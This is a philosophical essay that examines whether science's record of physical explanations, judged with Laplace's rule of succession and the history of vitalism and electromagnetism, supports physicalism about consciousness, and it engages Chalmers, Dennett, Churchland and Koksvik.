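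A dualist can object that lightning and fermentation are the wrong cases to count. Perhaps only puzzles about felt experience are relevant, such as why a headache hurts. Nobody has settled one of those to general satisfaction, so on that view there are no trials to count, and the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2 that such a puzzle will turn out to have a physical explanation.

We can't determine from the arithmetic which class consciousness belongs to. Someone who thinks the two classes equally reasonable could average the two answers, which gives about 71 percent. Replacing the ten successes with a thousand raises the average only to just under 75 percent. Physicalists therefore gain little by adding examples from chemistry, and would gain more from examples that resemble consciousness.

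Some cases in the record bear more directly on the mind. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of general paresis, a form of insanity that often brought delusions of grandeur. Their discovery showed that a mental illness had a physical cause. But most dualists already believed that the brain affects the mind, and the discovery doesn't explain why having a delusion feels like anything.

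Laplace himself did not think counting was enough. He took the sun to have risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, which by his rule makes the odds of another sunrise 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident. Similarly, what physiologists know about how neurons fire is better evidence about the brain than any number of successes in explaining lightning.

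The rule also supports a physical explanation for the next puzzle much better than for every puzzle, and causal closure is a claim about every physical effect. After ten successes, the chance that the next hundred puzzles will all have physical explanations is only 11/111, or about 10 percent. This is partly because the rule initially assigns almost no probability to a pattern without exceptions. Someone who began with even odds on such a pattern, and otherwise followed Laplace, would put the odds at 11 to 1 in its favor after the same ten successes.

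### Whether the mind is an exception

Koksvik argues that people who already find the arguments for dualism convincing have no reason to expect the trend to continue. They think the mind is the only thing in nature that isn't physical, so they aren't surprised that everything else is. For them, he says, the induction does "no independent work". He also makes a weaker claim, that the trend conflicts with the arguments for dualism, so we will have to wait and see.

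The first claim is partly right. Suppose someone in 1800 gave a probability of 25 percent to physicalism, 25 percent to the view that only the mind is an exception, and 50 percent to the view that life is an exception as well. Once physiologists ruled out the last view, the other two would each rise to 50 percent. Physicalism would become more likely, but not relative to the view that only the mind is an exception, because both views implied that living bodies are physical. Dualists did not invent the mind-only view as a retreat, since Descartes already thought of the body as a machine.

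However, people who made other exceptions also thought they had good reasons. Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, recalls that medieval physicists divided the world at the moon. They thought everything below it had a natural place, so rocks fell and smoke rose. They thought things above it had neither heaviness nor lightness, and that nothing learned on Earth could explain how those things moved. Newton later used one law to explain the motion of both falling bodies and planets. Churchland argues that it is too early to trust the line between consciousness and the rest of the brain's work, though she doesn't claim that this line is as misguided as the medieval one.

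Her example bears on Koksvik's argument in a way he doesn't discuss. His dualist sets the trend aside because of the arguments for dualism, but in the same history people were several times confident, and wrong, that a thing was too special for ordinary explanation. This should make dualists a little less sure of their arguments, unless those arguments differ from the ones that failed.

Koksvik also thinks the trend is weak in the case that matters, the brain. The philosopher Keith Campbell wrote in 1970 that research on the assumption that the brain obeys only physical and chemical laws had "not yet suffered a damaging reverse". Koksvik replies that neuroscientists know too little for such a reverse to have been likely, and that most of what they have is educated guesses about which brain areas go with which activities. This is fair about brain scans but not about single neurons, which physiologists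 had understood in detail for half a century when Koksvik wrote. Still, he accepts that a complete physical explanation of everything in the brain would refute interactionism.

### What counts as physical

Seventeenth-century materialists thought that matter was solid and inert and that bodies acted only by contact. If "physical" still meant that, the history of physics would be full of failed physical explanations, starting with gravity. But if "physical" means whatever physicists end up accepting, no puzzle could have a non-physical solution, and ten successes out of ten would be no evidence about the mind.

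The philosopher Carl Hempel posed a dilemma for physicalists, which Agustín Vicente explains in *Current Physics and "the Physical"*. If the physical is what current physics describes, then physicalism is probably false, because physicists will probably revise their theories. If the physical is what a final theory of physics will describe, then nobody knows what physicalism means, and that theory might include basic mental properties.

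Noam Chomsky made a similar point in 1968. Spurrett (2001), in *What Physical Properties Are*, quotes him as saying that if scientists can explain the mind at all, the explanation will be physical "for an uninteresting terminological reason", because people will stretch the word "physical" to cover whatever they find, as they did for gravitational and electromagnetic forces. Chomsky begins *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) with Hume's remark that Newton, while seeming to unveil some of nature's mysteries, also exposed "the imperfections of the mechanical philosophy". In Chomsky's view, nobody since Newton has had a definite idea of body to contrast with the mind.

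Chomsky is probably right about how people will use the word "physical". But in an appendix to Koksvik's thesis, John Bigelow and Koksvik point out that this doesn't settle the dispute. If we define "physical" clearly now, we can ask whether a future theory contains anything that isn't physical in our sense, whatever its supporters call it.

Smart did this by tying the word to present-day physics, but only for discussing the mind. He expected revolutions in physics, but thought they would make no difference to neurons, which are ordinary matter. *Current Physics and "the Physical"* proposes a more abstract account, on which the physical consists of energy, momentum, charge and a few other conserved quantities, the bodies that have them, and the forces by which bodies exchange them. These ideas have survived several changes of theory, so they may survive the next. But a mental force that conserved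 energy, such as the one White imagines, might also fit this description, and then interactionism could be a kind of physicalism.

*Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of physics. Physicists have repeatedly replaced their theories, which suggests that they will replace the current ones. But the facts described by a later theory have generally determined the facts that the earlier theory got right. General relativity, for example, explains why Newton's law works so well, and even for the shift of Mercury's perihelion, the two theories' predictions differ by only about 43 arcseconds a century. If this pattern continues, a new physics will still not need mental causes to predict what neurons do. The pattern is less reassuring about what things are in themselves, since Einstein kept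 most of Newton's numerical predictions but replaced the force of gravity with curved spacetime.

Montero and Papineau avoid the dilemma by defining the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental. We can recognise a pain or a belief without knowing what physics will look like in 300 years, so this definition has a clear meaning today. In Jessica Wilson's 2006 version, something is physical if current or future physicists can describe it at least approximately and it is not fundamentally mental.

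Vicente objects that physicalists also deny that there are irreducible astrological influences or acts of God, and that defining "physical" as "not mental" does not exclude an astrological force. Nobody could list everything the definition would have to rule out. But Vicente allows that it works well enough if the only question is about the mind, as it is here.

Under this definition, the second premise of the induction could have been false. In the thirteen settled anomalies listed earlier, from the orbit of Uranus to the OPERA neutrinos, the accepted laws or beliefs survived nine times and changed four times. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of 10/15, or 67 percent, that present physics will survive the next anomaly. No case required anything fundamentally mental, so the rule gives a probability of 14/15, or 93 percent, that the next anomaly will have a non-mental explanation.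 But hardly anyone suspected a mind in these cases, so we can infer very little from them about whether experiences such as headaches are physical.

### The comparison with life

Life is a better comparison, because many people thought it couldn't be explained physically. In 1790 Immanuel Kant wrote that it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that nobody had designed. Churchland's high-school biology teacher was still a vitalist, and told the class that he couldn't imagine how to get living things out of dead molecules.

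Churchland thinks philosophers who call consciousness inexplicable are making the teacher's mistake. They don't know how something works, or can't imagine how it could, and conclude that nobody could explain it physically. She says that what we can imagine is a fact about us and depends on how much science we know.

Colin McGinn, one of the philosophers Churchland accuses of arguing from ignorance, objected in The New York Review of Books that people clearly can infer some kinds of knowledge from ignorance. More importantly, the best arguments for dualism don't start from ignorance. Chalmers argues that physical accounts explain how things are arranged and what they do, and that how pain feels is not a matter of either. Churchland may think this is wrong, but it differs from the teacher's argument, which does start from ignorance.

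In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) makes the comparison with life more exact by imagining a vitalist who concedes that biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. The vitalist says the hard problem is life itself, because we can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist can't really imagine this, because being alive consists in doing these things. He says the same about anyone who claims to imagine a being that does everything a conscious person does but has no experience.

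Chalmers argues in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that comparing his position to vitalism requires an imaginary vitalist. Real vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could reproduce, develop or heal itself, and they stopped doubting when biologists showed how it does. Chalmers doesn't doubt that brains can perform every function of the mind, such as telling colours apart or reporting a pain. He asks why experience accompanies those functions, and learning more about how the brain performs them doesn't seem to answer that question.

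He treats other comparisons the same way. Physicists explained why heat expands metal, starts fires and passes from one body to another. They reasonably left out how heat feels, because they could leave that to whoever studied the mind. People who study consciousness can't pass the problem on to anyone else.

The historical evidence mostly supports Chalmers. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, points out that vitalism was never a single doctrine. Some vitalists claimed that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, by heating ammonia with cyanate. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, a leading chemist, decided that urea was not fully organic after all. Wöhler had also got his cyanate from animal horn, so life might still have played a part. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from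 purely inorganic materials, and vitalists gradually limited their claims to fewer substances and processes.

LaPorte argues that the refutation of vitalist claims by the discovery of mechanisms gives little support to the philosopher John Searle, who hopes that more knowledge of the brain's mechanisms will remove the mystery of consciousness as biochemistry removed the mystery of life. According to LaPorte, everyone knew from the start how to refute the claim that only living things could produce certain chemicals: make one in a flask without using anything from a living thing. Nobody can describe an experiment that would similarly show why a certain pattern of neural firing has to hurt.

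Yet Chalmers goes too far when he says that life never posed a separate hard problem, even for vitalists. The English botanist Nehemiah Grew argued in 1701 that arranging matter skilfully could not bring it to life, any more than assembling a watch makes its parts more alive. Grew sounds very much like Dennett's vitalist. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, defends Dennett's analogy and concludes that we should be sceptical of Chalmers's argument.

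Grew's example shows that an intelligent person can feel sure that something is missing from a mechanism when nothing is. It doesn't show that the physical account of pain is complete. Someone who insists that pain is still unexplained can point to the pain, but once biologists have explained everything a plant does, someone who insists that its life is still unexplained has nothing to point to.

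Dennett denies that this leaves anything over. He lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, such as his sinking feelings of foreboding and the way a vivid memory of a death can move him to tears. He thinks these are all functions, or dispositions to perform them, and that without them there would be nothing left to wonder about. Chalmers replies with an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has a hue, a brightness and a saturation. Without the hue there may be no colour left, but that doesn't make colour the same thing as hue. Experience might likewise depend on functions without being one.

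Chalmers adds that even Dennett calls his own position counterintuitive, so the burden is on Dennett to show that functions are all there is to explain. Chalmers seems right that Dennett should present an argument first. But how obvious a view seems is weaker evidence than Chalmers suggests, since it would have favoured the medieval physicists too.

Biology's success in explaining living things physically is evidence for causal closure. It supports Chalmers's expectation that everything the body does, including speech about experience, has a physical explanation. An epiphenomenalist can welcome this evidence, but an interactionist needs at least one function, somewhere between a headache and the hand movement it causes, that no physical mechanism fully explains. Vitalists repeatedly had to give up claims of this kind.

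### Electromagnetism as a model

Physicists came to treat charge and the electromagnetic field as basic instead of explaining them by matter in motion, and Chalmers takes this as a model for consciousness. He proposes that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge, and that further basic laws connect it to physical processes. Nobody can explain why such laws hold, but the same is true of the existence of mass.

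Dennett thinks comparing experience to the basic quantities of physics "backfires", because physicists had independent evidence for each of those quantities. He invents a theory called cutism, which says that since some things are just plain cute, physicists should treat cuteness as a basic quantity like mass and charge. He thinks Chalmers has no better evidence for basic experience than a cutist has for basic cuteness. Chalmers replies that experience is what he wants to explain, not something he postulates to explain something else. He asks what independent evidence physicists could give for space and time, when all the evidence for them is itself about where and when things happen.

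This is a good answer to the objection that nobody has evidence of experience, but it doesn't show that experience is basic. Electromagnetism is also a poor model for the theory Chalmers prefers. Charges push on other charges, and Maxwell's equations changed what physicists expected matter to do. Chalmers's laws would leave the physical laws unchanged, so experience would make no difference to how anything moves. The comparison suits interactionism better, but an interactionist would need a measurement comparable to Hertz's detection of radio waves.

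Laws connecting experience with the physical could still be precise. Gustav Fechner, who wanted an exact science of the relation between body and mind, proposed one in 1860. If I is the strength of a stimulus, S the strength of the sensation, and k a constant, then, with I measured relative to the faintest stimulus a person can detect:

S = k log I

Under Fechner's law, going from 10 candles to 20 should look like the same increase in brightness as going from 100 to 200. Later psychologists proposed other formulas, but any such law is equally compatible with physicalism and dualism. A dualist will say that the law connects a brain process with a sensation, while a physicalist can say that the sensation is a brain process and the law describes how that process responds to light.

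If physicists in 2100 accepted a basic law of experience, they would probably call it physics, as Chomsky predicts. But the law would refer to something fundamentally mental, so dualists, or perhaps panpsychists, would have been right. The mechanists of Newton's day lost their argument in the same way, even though their successors still called themselves materialists.

Bigelow and Koksvik suggest that dualism comes in degrees, and that we should ask people how dualist they are on a scale from one to ten. People would answer by comparing the upheaval they think science needs in order to explain the mind with a past one of similar size, such as the acceptance of continental drift or of action at a distance. Smart would be at one end of the scale and Descartes near the other. The early Frank Jackson, who accepted the physics of his day but thought that Mary learns something new, would be less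 of a dualist than Descartes.

The question is useful because it makes people say in advance what they expect. But the size of a change to physics is a poor measure of how much it supports dualism. Quantum theory was one of the largest changes in the history of physics, and on most interpretations it contains nothing mental. A small change would support dualism more if it included pain in the laws of physics.

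Physicists have also never had to add a basic quantity that appears only in something as complicated as a brain. Among the past additions, charge belongs to single electrons, and the nuclear forces act between particles far smaller than an atom. This pattern fits Smart's complaint about laws that mention billions of neurons. It counts less against panpsychists, who think that even simple things have some form of experience, though they then have to explain how the experiences of particles combine to form an experience such as a headache.

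### Which cases people remember

Physicalists infer that consciousness is physical partly from science's past success in explaining lightning, heat and life. This inference may rest on a biased sample, because they chose those examples from the puzzles scientists have solved and left out the ones that remain unsolved. Francis Bacon illustrated this kind of bias with a story about a man in a temple who saw paintings of people who had made vows to the gods and then survived shipwrecks, and who asked where the paintings were of those who had made vows and drowned.

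Churchland gives an example of an unsolved puzzle. People's signatures look recognisably theirs whether they write with either hand, with a foot or with the pen in their mouth, although each method uses different muscles. When she wrote, neuroscientists did not know how the brain stores a signature so that any of these muscles can produce it. She thinks we can conclude only that we don't yet understand the mechanism. That is reasonable, but it means that solved puzzles count in favour of physicalism and unsolved ones never count against it.

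The record of solved puzzles could mislead us badly. Suppose that 95 of 100 puzzles have physical solutions, and that scientists' methods can solve only those 95. After scientists have solved 90, their record is perfect, and Laplace's rule gives the next puzzle a 99 percent chance of having a physical solution. But the ten remaining puzzles include all five without one, so the chance for a puzzle picked at random from those ten is 50 percent. The rule goes wrong because scientists did not solve the puzzles in random order.

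The historical record would be weaker evidence if scientists had solved only the puzzles that seemed most physical. But Kant's blade of grass seemed among the most hopeless cases, and biologists now know a great deal about how grass grows and how its ancestors evolved. Investigators have also looked directly for non-physical causes, in living bodies and with random devices, and a clear success would have become famous. People were more likely to forget small anomalies blamed on faulty equipment. Those cases matter most to an interactionist who expects small effects, and nobody knows how many there were.

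Physical explanations have failed too. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and in the early nineteenth century, phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Better physical explanations replaced both. So even if the record makes it likely that consciousness has some physical explanation, it does not make any particular current theory of consciousness likely.
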